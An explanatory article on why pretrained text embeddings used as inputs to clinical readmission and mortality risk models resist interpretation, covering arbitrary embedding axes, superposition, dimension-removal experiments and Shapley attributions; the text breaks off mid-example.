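# Pretrained embeddings as inputs to clinical and other high-stakes risk models: what can and cannot be explained

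## Named features and dense embeddings in clinical risk models

A clinical risk model is a formula or program that uses information about a patient to estimate the probability of an event, such as death during a hospital stay or readmission within 30 days of discharge. Hospitals use these estimates to decide whom to admit, monitor and call after discharge. For a long time, the inputs were few enough for a clinician to recite. LACE, a readmission score used for comparison in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), has four: the length of the stay, how acute the admission was, an index of the patient's other diseases, and the number of emergency visits in the past six months. These inputs are named features. Each has a stated meaning, and anyone with access to the patient's record can check its value.

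Some newer models take dense embeddings as input instead. A dense embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, mostly non-zero, that a pretrained model, called the encoder, computes to represent a text, a record or an image. A second and usually much simpler model, the downstream model, computes a risk from the list. The list may contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, called dimensions. Nobody has assigned a meaning to any of them, so each is identified only by its position in the list, such as the 412th dimension.

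### One patient, two pipelines

A hypothetical 74-year-old patient is about to go home from the hospital. Her latest blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, is high at 1.9 mg/dL. She has had two hospital admissions in the past year, and a note in her record says that she lives alone and often misses doses of her medicines. The hospital wants to know how likely she is to be readmitted within 30 days, both for medical reasons and because US hospitals with unusually high readmission rates pay penalties.

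In the first pipeline, a logistic regression reads named features. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a starting value, and converts the total into a probability:

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{score}}}$$

The score is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a 64-year-old with a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL and no recent admissions scores −2.32, a risk of about 9 percent. This is close to the 8.91 percent readmission rate in the hospital data that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes. Suppose also, using made-up weights, that the model adds 0.01 for each further year of age, 0.4 for each further mg/dL of creatinine and 0.35 for each recent admission. A 74-year-old patient with a creatinine of 1.9 and two recent admissions then gains 0.10 for her age, 0.36 for creatinine and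 0.70 for admissions, so her score is −1.16 and her risk is about 24 percent.

Anyone can redo that sum on paper and see that the admissions contributed most of the total and the note contributed nothing. A logistic regression has no column for missed doses unless somebody builds one, either by reading the notes or by writing a program that searches them for phrases.

The second pipeline first writes the record out as text. *Enriching Tabular Data with Contextual LLM Embeddings* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2024) joins the columns of a table as "name: value" pairs, while *LLM Embeddings for Deep Learning on Tabular Data* (Koloski, Margeloiu and colleagues, 2025) puts each column into the template "This {col} is {value}". The patient's text might read "Age: 74. Creatinine (mg/dL): 1.9 (high). Inpatient visits in the past year: 2", followed by the note.

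The format used to turn a health record into text determines what information reaches the encoder. The preprint *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2025) listed the last three values of 24 common measurements, each with its unit and a flag for low, normal or high. The final version, published under the same title (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2026), uses a plain list that keeps only the most recent occurrence of each medical code. Under that rule, a creatinine that has climbed from 1.1 to 1.9 in a month looks the same as one that has stayed at 1.9 for years, and two admissions filed under one visit code would appear as a single line.

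The encoder splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token. Those numbers depend on the surrounding text, so "misses" gets different numbers beside "doses" than beside "her husband". A typical length is 768. The result so far is one list per token, perhaps several thousand lists for a long record, and the downstream model needs a single list of fixed length. Pooling supplies it. The usual method, mean pooling, averages the token lists position by position:

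$$e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the list for token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. If a text had three tokens whose lists began with 0.3, −0.6 and 0.9, the embedding would begin with 0.2. Every token therefore contributes to every dimension. Older encoders accept only 512 tokens at a time, so Hegselmann and colleagues split the text for these encoders into as many as eight chunks, embedded each one and averaged the chunk embeddings. Their larger encoders produced embeddings of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers instead of 768.

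The last step in the second pipeline is the downstream model, which in this study is again a logistic regression. It uses the formula above, with 768 or 4,096 weights instead of three. The encoder is opaque, but the downstream model is as transparent as before. A reader can look up that dimension 412 had a value of −0.41 and a weight of 0.08, and so lowered the patient's score by 0.03, but has nothing to compare that contribution with.

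Developers can also put the embedding beside the named features and train the downstream model on both. In *TabText*, Villalobos Carballo, Na and colleagues (2022) add a 768-number embedding to a hospital's ordinary columns and train boosted trees, a model built from many small decision trees, on the combined table. Kasneci and Kasneci first compress the embedding to 50 weighted mixtures of its original dimensions and keep the ten most useful. This makes the table smaller but adds another step between its columns and the record.

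Developers usually compare such models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so halving every risk predicted by an accurate model would leave its AUROC unchanged, even though it would then badly underestimate each patient's risk.

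### Where the numbers come from

Pretraining sets an encoder's weights by fitting a large neural network to a task that does not require known patient outcomes. Jiang and colleagues pretrained an encoder called NYUTron on 7.25 million clinical notes, containing 4.1 billion words, from 387,144 patients of NYU Langone Health in New York. They hid words at random and adjusted the network to predict them better. To complete "she often misses her ___", a network needs internal numbers that reflect what tends to follow such phrases in clinical notes. Developers later reuse these numbers.

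Other encoders are first trained on other tasks. CLMBR-T-Base, which several of these studies use, works on medical codes instead of words. Its developers trained it on 2.57 million records from Stanford Medicine to predict the next code in each patient's history. The encoders that Hegselmann and colleagues tested began as general language models that predict the next word, and their main one was trained on about 36 trillion tokens of general text. A further round of training, called contrastive learning, then makes the embeddings of related texts more similar and those of unrelated texts less similar.

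None of these tasks involves readmission. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pretrained a family of models named Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of hospital records mixed with 627 billion tokens from the internet, and tested them during pretraining. The models improved at reading comprehension as pretraining went on, but their predictions of outcomes such as readmission stayed near chance, or below it. They had to learn the link between a record and an outcome from labelled cases, meaning past patients whose outcome the hospital already knew.

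Fine-tuning NYUTron and Lang1 on labelled cases changed the weights of the language models themselves. In the pipeline described above, the encoder stays frozen and only the downstream model learns from outcomes. Freezing the encoder takes less compute and lets one embedding serve many tasks, but it also means that the embedding's 768 numbers were not chosen to predict readmission.

### Why developers use them

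The clearest reason to use embeddings is that they can represent free text, such as the patient's note. The note records that she lives alone and misses doses, and both facts bear directly on whether she will be readmitted. Jiang and colleagues argue that clinicians already record what matters in their notes, and that relying on structured inputs is part of why most published risk models are never used in clinical practice.

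Structured data can take a lot of manual work to prepare. Villalobos Carballo and colleagues used hospital tables that an earlier team of researchers and hospital specialists had spent about a year obtaining, cleaning and processing. One column recorded sedation scores in the form "-4 → deep sedation", which ordinary software cannot treat as a number without code to extract the −4. The entry can be used unchanged when it is written into a sentence. They estimate that their text version took a couple of hours of manual work. They also concede that the added embeddings make the model's output harder to interpret, and they leave that problem to future research.

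Hospitals record diagnoses, drugs and procedures in coding systems with tens of thousands of entries, and these systems differ between countries and often between sites. CLMBR-T-Base has a fixed vocabulary of 26,249 codes. When Hegselmann and colleagues applied it to UK Biobank, a British research cohort whose records contained 50,702 distinct codes, they could match only 16 percent of those codes, covering a quarter of the recorded events. An encoder that reads text needs only a written description of each code. A UCLA team that turns emergency records into text makes the same point in UCLA Health's *AI model converts hospital records into text for better emergency care decisions*, saying that the method moves more easily between institutions with different data standards. Code-based encoders can also be used at other sites, with more preparation. In *Cross-continental generalizability of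 EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) converted records of 99,884 admissions at an Italian hospital to a common data format, then applied CLMBR-T-Base to predict length of stay.

Labelled examples are still scarce. EHRSHOT, the public benchmark of Stanford records that Hegselmann and colleagues used, has 2,609 training examples for 30-day readmission, of which only 370 are readmissions. Pretraining reduces the number of labels a model needs. NYUTron reached an AUROC of 0.75 on readmission with about 10,000 labelled notes, while the same network without pretraining needed about 100,000. The benefit shrinks as labels accumulate, so a hospital with hundreds of thousands of labelled discharges has much less to gain than a clinic studying a rare disease.

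### What a name provides

It is more useful to compare these two pipelines by their inputs than by their models, although most definitions of interpretability concern the model. Specifically, we ask what a person can do with an input because it has a name.

A feature named "creatinine" has a known unit and a plausible range, so a value of 168 in a column of mg/dL is an obvious mistake, probably from a laboratory that reports in micromoles per litre (1.9 mg/dL is about 168 µmol/L). The name also lets a nurse look up the result and its date in the chart, and lets a doctor compare the model with medical knowledge. Caruana and colleagues made this comparison with blood urea nitrogen (BUN), another marker of kidney function. Their model of death from pneumonia assigned low risk to values under 30 and high risk to values from 50 to 200. This fits medical knowledge, since 10 to 20 is healthy and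 values above 30 can mean kidney damage, heart failure or bleeding in the gut.

A patient can also dispute a named feature. If one of the two admissions on her record belongs to another woman with the same surname, she can say so, the hospital can correct the count, and the first pipeline will return a risk of about 18 percent instead of 24. Some named features, unlike her age, also identify something to treat. If she has missed doses, a pill organiser or a call from a pharmacist might help.

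A feature's contribution to a risk score does not show what would happen if a doctor changed that feature. In the readmission data of Caruana and colleagues, one patient had a predicted risk of about 93 percent, and the six largest contributions all came from drugs, including two cancer drugs and ondansetron, which treats nausea caused by chemotherapy. A doctor would not stop the ondansetron to lower the score, because the drugs are signs of aggressive treatment for a cancer that may not be responding. As Caruana and colleagues write, "The model is not causal"; it has learned only that large doses are associated with readmission.

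Dimension 412 of an embedding has no unit, no normal range and no entry in the chart, and a patient cannot tell whether her value for it is wrong. Named features can help explain a prediction even when a model has thousands of them. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues had 3,956 features, about five times as many as a 768-number embedding has dimensions. Instead of going through the whole model, they examined three patients and sorted the terms by how much each added to the patient's risk. This worked because a doctor would recognise the name of each term. Sorting 768 dimensions by contribution is just as easy, but it produces a list of position numbers that a doctor could not interpret.

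### Where names fall short

Even named features can be hard to interpret when they are correlated. Creatinine and BUN, both inputs in the pneumonia data, rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose BUN were always 15 times creatinine. A model could then give creatinine a weight of 0.4 and BUN a weight of zero, or use 0.1 and 0.02, or 0.7 and −0.02. All three versions produce the same score for every patient, yet the first implies that BUN is irrelevant, the second that it is harmful and the third that it is protective. Real laboratory values are less tightly linked, so the data do favour some weights over others, but often only weakly. Although the names are accurate, a doctor cannot use them to tell how much of the risk belongs to each test.

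Counts of admissions have the same problem. Another high-risk patient in the readmission study had 40 inpatient admissions in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. All four counts include the four most recent admissions. The model has a separate term for each count, and these terms added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the score.

Most patients in the pneumonia data have a BUN of zero, because the people who assembled the data entered zero when a test was not done or when they assumed the result was normal. The model assigns these patients a lower risk, presumably because doctors do not order the test for people who look well. The "BUN" column therefore partly measures a doctor's impression. The problem is worse for heart rate, which is zero for 91 percent of patients and has no recorded values between 40 and 120. But the feature's name made the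 problem recognizable, since a living patient cannot have a heart rate of zero, and the odd shape of the risk curve led Caruana and colleagues to look at how the values had been recorded.

Converting a patient's record to text still requires a decision about how to handle missing values. In their preprint, Hegselmann and colleagues put "No recent data" beside a test without a result. Villalobos Carballo and colleagues got their best results by leaving missing values out of the text, even though some of them have a definite meaning. In their data, for example, a missing do-not-resuscitate entry means that the patient did not sign the form.

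Billing codes are a harder case for the definition than missing tests. Suppose the patient's record carries a code for chronic kidney disease. Her hospital enters this code freely because it raises the payment for a stay, while a hospital across town enters it only after repeated abnormal tests. The code has a clear name, it matches the chart because it is in the chart, and its weight in the model will probably look medically sensible, so none of these checks reveals a problem. But at her hospital the code partly reflects billing practice, and if the model is used at the other hospital, the same code will describe a different kind of patient. The name is falsely reassuring here, although someone who doubts the kidney diagnosis can at least use it to decide what to check, such as the creatinine results.

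The best-known case of a misleading named feature is asthma. In the mid-1990s, a large project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best, reaching an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method in the same project learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana's AAAS talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes how the team took the rule to the project's doctors. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought said that the pattern was probably real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was good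 enough that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The rule accurately described the data, but it was dangerous to use for admissions, because a hospital that followed it would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept them alive. The team could easily fix the logistic regression by setting the weight on asthma to zero or a positive value. The neural networks had surely learned the same pattern, and they could also be corrected for asthma. The team dropped them anyway because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received especially aggressive care, and a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective.

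Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 named features. They used a model that adds up one curve per feature and a handful of two-feature interactions, each of which a doctor can inspect as a graph. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not flagged. The researchers suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but leave that for doctors to investigate. The most natural reading of the asthma graph, that asthma protects people, is false. The graph shows only that risk falls, and a person has to find out why from other sources.

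The neural networks of the 1990s also had named inputs, including asthma, but this did not make them safe to use. The team learned of the problem from a different model trained on the same data. Still, the named input made some repairs possible. The team could have removed the asthma column or retrained the network without asthmatic patients. With an embedding, the closest equivalent to removing the column is deleting the word "asthma" from the text before encoding it, but the medication list would still include inhalers, which suggest asthma.

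## Why a single embedding dimension has no fixed meaning

An embedding has no single dimension for asthma or creatinine, for two reasons. First, its axes are largely arbitrary, because pretraining determines where the embeddings of different texts lie relative to one another, but often not which way the axes point. Second, an encoder can store one concept across many dimensions and mix many concepts in one dimension. Rotating the axes to a better angle would fix the first problem, but it cannot fix the second if the encoder stores more concepts than the embedding has dimensions.

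### Arbitrary axes

Take two named features, age and creatinine, and standardise them, so that 0 is the average patient and 1 is one standard deviation above average. A patient with an age of 1 and a creatinine of 2 is a point on a sheet of graph paper. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and leave the point where it is. Its new coordinates are

$$\frac{1+2}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 2.12 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2-1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

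The rotation loses no information. Adding the new coordinates and dividing by √2 recovers the creatinine, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 recovers the age. But the first new coordinate combines age and creatinine, so different patients can have the same value. A patient with an age of 2 and a creatinine of 1 also scores 2.12, as does a patient with an age of 3 and average creatinine.

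A linear model works equally well with either pair of numbers. Suppose it gives age a weight of 0.3 and creatinine a weight of 0.5, so that this patient scores 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. Turning the weights by the same 45 degrees makes them about 0.57 and 0.14, and the score is then 1.2 + 0.1, which is again 1.3, although the contributions of the two inputs look quite different. The same holds for any number of dimensions. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ is a table of numbers that rotates or mirrors the axes and preserves every length and angle, which means that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. For weights $w$ and an embedding $z$,

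$$(Qw)\cdot(Qz) = w^\top Q^\top Q\, z = w\cdot z$$

A developer who rotated every embedding and trained a new logistic regression would also get the same predictions as before. This is true even with the common ridge penalty, because it depends only on the length of the weight vector. The accuracy of such a model therefore cannot be used to determine which set of axes is the "real" one.

Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, states as a proposition that individual embedding dimensions have no fixed meaning in models that learn their embeddings and linear prediction layer together. In these models, each value of a categorical input, such as a diagnosis code, has its own learned vector. Multiplying all the vectors for one input by an orthogonal matrix and adjusting the weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged, so no amount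 of data could distinguish between the versions. Other invertible matrices would also preserve the predictions, but they would distort the distances between categories. Papageorgiou concludes that people should interpret the model's predictive performance and the relationships in the data, not the coordinate values.

That proof covers embeddings trained on the outcome itself. A frozen text encoder depends instead on its pretraining objective, and the usual objectives leave much the same freedom. Contrastive training compares two texts by the dot product of their embeddings, or by the cosine of the angle between them, and rotating all the embeddings together changes neither. A model that predicts words scores each word by the dot product of its internal vector and a stored vector for that word, so rotating both sets of vectors together has no effect. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point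 out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying any invertible transformation to word embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model with completely different axes. They say that such a representation has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing makes its axes differ from any other directions. Linear autoencoders, which compress data and then reconstruct it, have the same freedom, as Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (2026) explain in *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*. Each training run still ends with a particular set of axes, but the objective doesn't determine which one.

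Engineers sometimes rotate embeddings on purpose. To store embeddings in as few bits as possible, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, first used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and kept only the leading directions. This left most of the variation in the first few coordinates, which is awkward when every coordinate is rounded to the same few bits, so they multiplied the result by a random orthogonal matrix to spread the variation evenly. They tried three different random matrices with the encoder gte-Qwen2. Each matrix made dimension 1 a different mixture of the directions they had kept, yet the scores hardly changed at most sizes. Classification scores varied more when they kept very few dimensions.

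### How concepts spread over dimensions

Superposition would prevent anyone from labeling each axis, even if someone found a rotation that corrected for the arbitrary choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues use the term for a representation that stores more features than it has dimensions, which is possible when the features rarely occur together.

Suppose an encoder has two dimensions and three conditions to record: sickle cell disease, cystic fibrosis and Parkinson's disease. Hardly any patient has more than one. The encoder can give each condition a direction, 120 degrees apart:

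| Condition | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | 1 | 0 |
| Cystic fibrosis | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Parkinson's disease | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A patient with cystic fibrosis alone gets the embedding (−0.5, 0.87). The test for each condition is the dot product of the embedding with that condition's direction. This gives 1 for cystic fibrosis and −0.5 for each of the other two conditions, so replacing negative values with zero produces the correct diagnosis. Two numbers can therefore represent three conditions, but the results become misleading when a patient has more than one. A patient with both sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis scores 0.5 on each, as if both were half present, and a patient with all three conditions has the embedding (0, 0), the same as a patient with none.

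Dimension 1 responds to all three conditions here, and two of the three conditions use both dimensions. Rotating the axes cannot give each condition its own dimension, because there are three conditions and only two axes. The arrangement also limits what a logistic regression can learn, because it has no step that turns negative values into zero. The three directions add up to zero, so the amounts that the three conditions add to the risk score must also add up to zero, whatever weights the model learns. If the model raises the risk for two of the conditions, it has to lower it for the third. With hundreds of dimensions, conditions can interfere with one another far less, but some interference remains whenever there are more directions than dimensions.

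Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five invented features, some more important than others, into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A purely linear network stored only as many features as it had dimensions.

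"Toy Models of Superposition" warns that it is very unclear how far its results carry over to real networks. Diagnoses do seem to be the kind of sparse feature it studies, since most patients lack most diagnoses, and there are far more medical codes than the 768 dimensions of an embedding. An embedding also has room for many codes, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But an encoder may not store many of those codes, so their number only suggests that they share dimensions.

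### Removing dimensions

Deleting dimensions gives more direct evidence that real text encoders spread information across dimensions. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, deleted a random half of the dimensions from six encoders' embeddings and measured performance on 14 retrieval tasks (finding the documents that answer a query) and 12 classification tasks. They repeated the random choice ten times. The table gives the average share of the original score that remained.

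| Encoder | Dimensions before removal | Retrieval (%) | Classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet (base) | 768 | 97.7 | 96.6 |
| Contriever | 768 | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| E5 (large) | 1,024 | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 94.6 | 97.4 |
| Sentence-T5 (base) | 768 | 95.9 | 97.8 |

The paper's summary reports a loss of under 10 percent, but Contriever's loss on retrieval was larger. The other losses were small, and they varied little between the ten random choices.

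They also removed dimensions one at a time. For E5 (large), removing any one of 430 dimensions raised the average classification score, and removing any one of the other 594 lowered it. For retrieval, the corresponding counts were 308 and 716, so at least 122 dimensions hurt classification but helped retrieval. No dimension of any encoder was harmful on all 13 retrieval datasets. The changes were tiny, within about 0.0006 on a classification score of 0.71, so for many dimensions the sign may be noise. Still, it would be hard to assign a dimension a fixed role when even its usefulness depends on the task.

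Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, removed a much larger share of the dimensions. Most of the encoders they tested take a short instruction or prefix describing the task along with the text. They kept only the first few dimensions of each embedding and trained logistic regressions to classify product reviews, film reviews and online comments. Embeddings from gte-Qwen2 have 3,584 dimensions, and keeping just eight barely lowered its classification score. With two, it still scored 76.34, slightly above the 75.69 that E5-large scored with all 1,024 of its dimensions. Clustering and retrieval needed more dimensions. Cutting to 128 dimensions lowered the clustering score by about 0.8 points for gte-Qwen2 and about 13 points for E5-large. In retrieval, gte-Qwen2 lost about 1.5 points at 512 dimensions.

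Choosing the dimensions at random instead of taking the first ones gave similar results. If the tone of a review were encoded in only one of the 3,584 dimensions, a random eight would almost never include it. The information must therefore be available from many different small sets of dimensions.

The instruction placed before the text also affects the embedding. Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same Wikipedia texts under different instructions and estimated the embeddings' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of values needed to describe how they vary. For gte-Qwen2, it was about 11 with instructions for clustering, 22 for classification and 32 to 36 for retrieval. So for this kind of encoder, what a given dimension contains depends partly on the instruction the developer puts before the patient's record.

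This spare capacity is compatible with superposition, which is supposed to come from a shortage of room, if broad distinctions, such as good and bad reviews, are stored many times over while fine ones are crowded together. Kisako and colleagues compressed each gte-Qwen2 embedding to eight bits and kept 99.5 percent of its classification score, but at that size no method they tried kept more than 5.9 percent of its retrieval score. Takeshita and colleagues found a similar gap when they halved the internal list of numbers that a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, uses to choose the next word. The model kept almost 99 percent of its score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 77 percent to under 5. None of these experiments involved predicting patient outcomes. A hospital that halved its embeddings might well see no change in AUROC and still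 lose the information that distinguished a rare disease, since a few patients hardly affect an average.

### Fixed, special and ordered axes

A hospital uses one frozen encoder, so the rotation stays fixed and the same text gives the same embedding each time, apart from rounding. If dimension 412 is −0.41 for a patient today, it will be −0.41 for the same text next year, unless somebody changes the encoder. An analyst can therefore plot the values of dimension 412 across all patients and notice when they drift, and anything the analyst learns about the dimension stays true of that encoder. But freezing the encoder doesn't give the dimension a name or a normal range.

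Some networks also have axes that are special. Many layers end with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, often by replacing negative values with zero. For a patient with an age of −1 and a creatinine of 2, applying this function and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), while rotating first gives (0.71, 2.12). Because the order matters, the next layer cannot simply undo a rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested this in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* by rotating and freezing the layers of a small image classifier one after another, retraining the later layers each time. Retraining could not repair the damage, and the errors grew about as much as if they had left the frozen layers untrained.

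It is less clear whether different networks learn the same special axes. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, found that the units of image networks trained from different random starts, with different designs and on different datasets, matched better than they did after a random rotation. Brown and colleagues found that networks trained from different starts do not converge on one set of axes, and that, except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched each other less well than two untrained ones did. The two studies tested different things, and both can be right if the axes are partly shared. Neither study identifies what the axes represent, and Khosla and Williams say that most hidden units are not semantically meaningful, as far as they can tell.

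There is less reason to expect special axes in text embeddings than in these image networks. Text embeddings usually come from the end of a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and Elhage and colleagues list this stream among the representations without a privileged basis. In practice the axes are not perfectly interchangeable. Takeshita and colleagues found between 1 and 32 outlier dimensions in each encoder, with average values far from the rest, and a random rotation would spread such outliers across many dimensions. For five of the six encoders, though, removing the outliers had no more effect than removing the same number of ordinary dimensions. For E5-Mistral, removing them slightly improved retrieval. The unusual averages of these dimensions are no evidence that they represent anything a doctor would recognise.

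Matryoshka training orders an embedding's dimensions so that the most useful information comes first. The developer applies the training objective to the whole embedding and also to shorter versions of it, such as the first 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers, so the first 64 have to work without the rest. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) names Qwen3-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma among the recent encoders trained this way. The researchers trained five pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they used Matryoshka training, and found that the early dimensions of the Matryoshka versions varied much more between texts. The practical gain was limited, since the ordinary encoders did as well or better until about 80 percent of the dimensions were removed.

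Matryoshka training reduces the freedom to rotate. Talukder and colleagues show that the usual version still allows any rotation within a block of dimensions, such as 65 to 128, because the objective never separates them. If the developer applies the objective at every length from 1 upwards, only the sign of each dimension remains free. They prove that for a linear autoencoder whose directions must be perpendicular, the resulting axes are the principal components, in order, provided no two explain the same amount of variation.

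In the age and creatinine example, suppose the two are positively correlated, as they may well be among hospital patients. The principal components of two standardised, positively correlated variables always lie at 45 degrees to the original axes, so full Matryoshka training would settle on 2.12 and 0.71 (or the same numbers with a minus sign). These axes are unique, but they are still neither age nor creatinine. The first is only the direction in which these patients happened to differ most, which is not enough reason for a doctor to call it "frailty". The axes also depend on the training objective. When Talukder and colleagues trained to separate known classes, the axes lined up with the directions that best separate those classes, almost perfectly on synthetic data and less well on real images. An encoder pretrained to match related texts has axes suited, at most, to matching texts.

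The argument about rotation applies only to models that take weighted sums, whereas a decision tree tests one input at a time, such as whether dimension 412 is above 0.3. Suppose that patients are at high risk whenever their standardised creatinine is above 1.5. With the original axes, a tree can capture this rule in one split. After the rotation, the boundary runs diagonally, where the two new coordinates add up to 2.12, and the tree has to approximate it with a staircase of many splits. With limited data, the approximation will be rough and will misclassify some patients near the boundary. A logistic regression with a lasso penalty is also sensitive to rotation, because the penalty depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which falls from 0.8 to 0.71 in the earlier example.

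The axes do matter for boosted trees like those of Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, which choose thresholds on the existing axes to separate the outcomes in the training data. But this does not give the axes a clinical meaning. If anything, trees make arbitrary axes more worrying, because an orientation that nobody chose for a clinical reason can change a patient's predicted risk.

### What would give a dimension a meaning

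Identifiability is the question of when a model must recover the true factors behind its data. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recovering those factors up to permutation and rescaling from recovering them only up to a linear mixture. An encoder that returned twice the creatinine followed by minus the age would meet the stricter standard, and somebody could label its two outputs and convert them back to the original units. An encoder that returned 2.12 and 0.71, each a mixture of creatinine and age, would meet only the weaker standard. Its outputs would together retain all the information, but neither could be labeled as creatinine or age.

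To justify labelling a dimension "creatinine", a developer would have to show that its value rises and falls with creatinine in patients whose creatinine is known. The value should also stay the same when only other things change, such as the patient's age or the wording of the note. One test is to edit only the creatinine in the text and see which dimensions change. With mean pooling, nearly all of them probably will. The relationship between the dimension and creatinine would also have to hold for new patients and at other hospitals.

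A high correlation alone is poor evidence. Joshi and colleagues examined a popular score that pairs each known factor with the dimension that correlates with it best. When the factors were themselves strongly correlated, the score reached 0.97 for encoders that mixed them all together. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen are correlated in just this way. The score also rises by chance when there are many dimensions and few patients, roughly as

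$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

for $m$ dimensions and $n$ patients. With 768 dimensions of pure noise and 100 patients, the best match for creatinine would have a correlation of about 0.36. With 10,000 patients it would be about 0.04.

There can also be more than one correct set of names for the dimensions. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit, where voltage is current times resistance, so a description can use any two of the three. Similarly, laboratories estimate the kidneys' filtration rate from creatinine, age and sex, so it would be just as correct to name a dimension that tracked the filtration rate as one that tracked creatinine. The choice of description depends on what the doctor needs to know, so it cannot be made from the embedding alone.

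A developer could give one dimension a fixed meaning by training it to equal the measured creatinine, but this would only add a named feature whose value is already in the record. The alternative is to look for directions in the embedding instead of single dimensions. In the rotated example, multiplying both coordinates by 0.71 and adding them gives 2, the patient's creatinine, even though neither coordinate is creatinine. Finding those two multipliers requires a set of patients with measured creatinine. When an encoder stores more concepts than it has dimensions, each such reading also includes some interference from other concepts, a problem that sparse autoencoders are designed to address.

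## What attribution to single embedding dimensions shows

Feature attribution divides a model's prediction into contributions from its inputs. SHAP, the usual software, works as easily on 768 embedding dimensions as on three named features, and several medical studies have published the resulting charts. Even when the arithmetic is correct, a clinician can learn almost nothing from such a chart, because the contributions depend on the embedding's arbitrary axes. Treating the whole embedding as one input gives a cruder answer that a clinician can sometimes use.

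### How Shapley values divide a prediction

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. In a risk model, the inputs take the place of the people and the score takes the place of the proceeds. Imagine revealing a patient's inputs to the model one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the score changes each time. An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. The formula, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give it, is

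$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any subset of $N$ without input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Four requirements, or axioms, single out this formula:

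- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and a reference score.
- Symmetry: two inputs that have the same effect in every subset get equal contributions.
- Dummy: an input that never has an effect gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

In a linear model, learning the value of input $i$ replaces its average $\mu_i$ with the patient's own value $x_i$. This changes the score by the same amount whatever else the model already has, so there is nothing to average, and the contribution is

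$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

The amounts that age (0.10), creatinine (0.36) and admissions (0.70) added in the readmission example are therefore Shapley values, with the 64-year-old as the reference.

### How rotation changes the contributions

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, each with an average of zero. A patient's values are z = (3, 1), and the weights are w = (1, 1). The score is 4 and the contributions are 3 and 1, so dimension 1 seems to matter three times as much as dimension 2.

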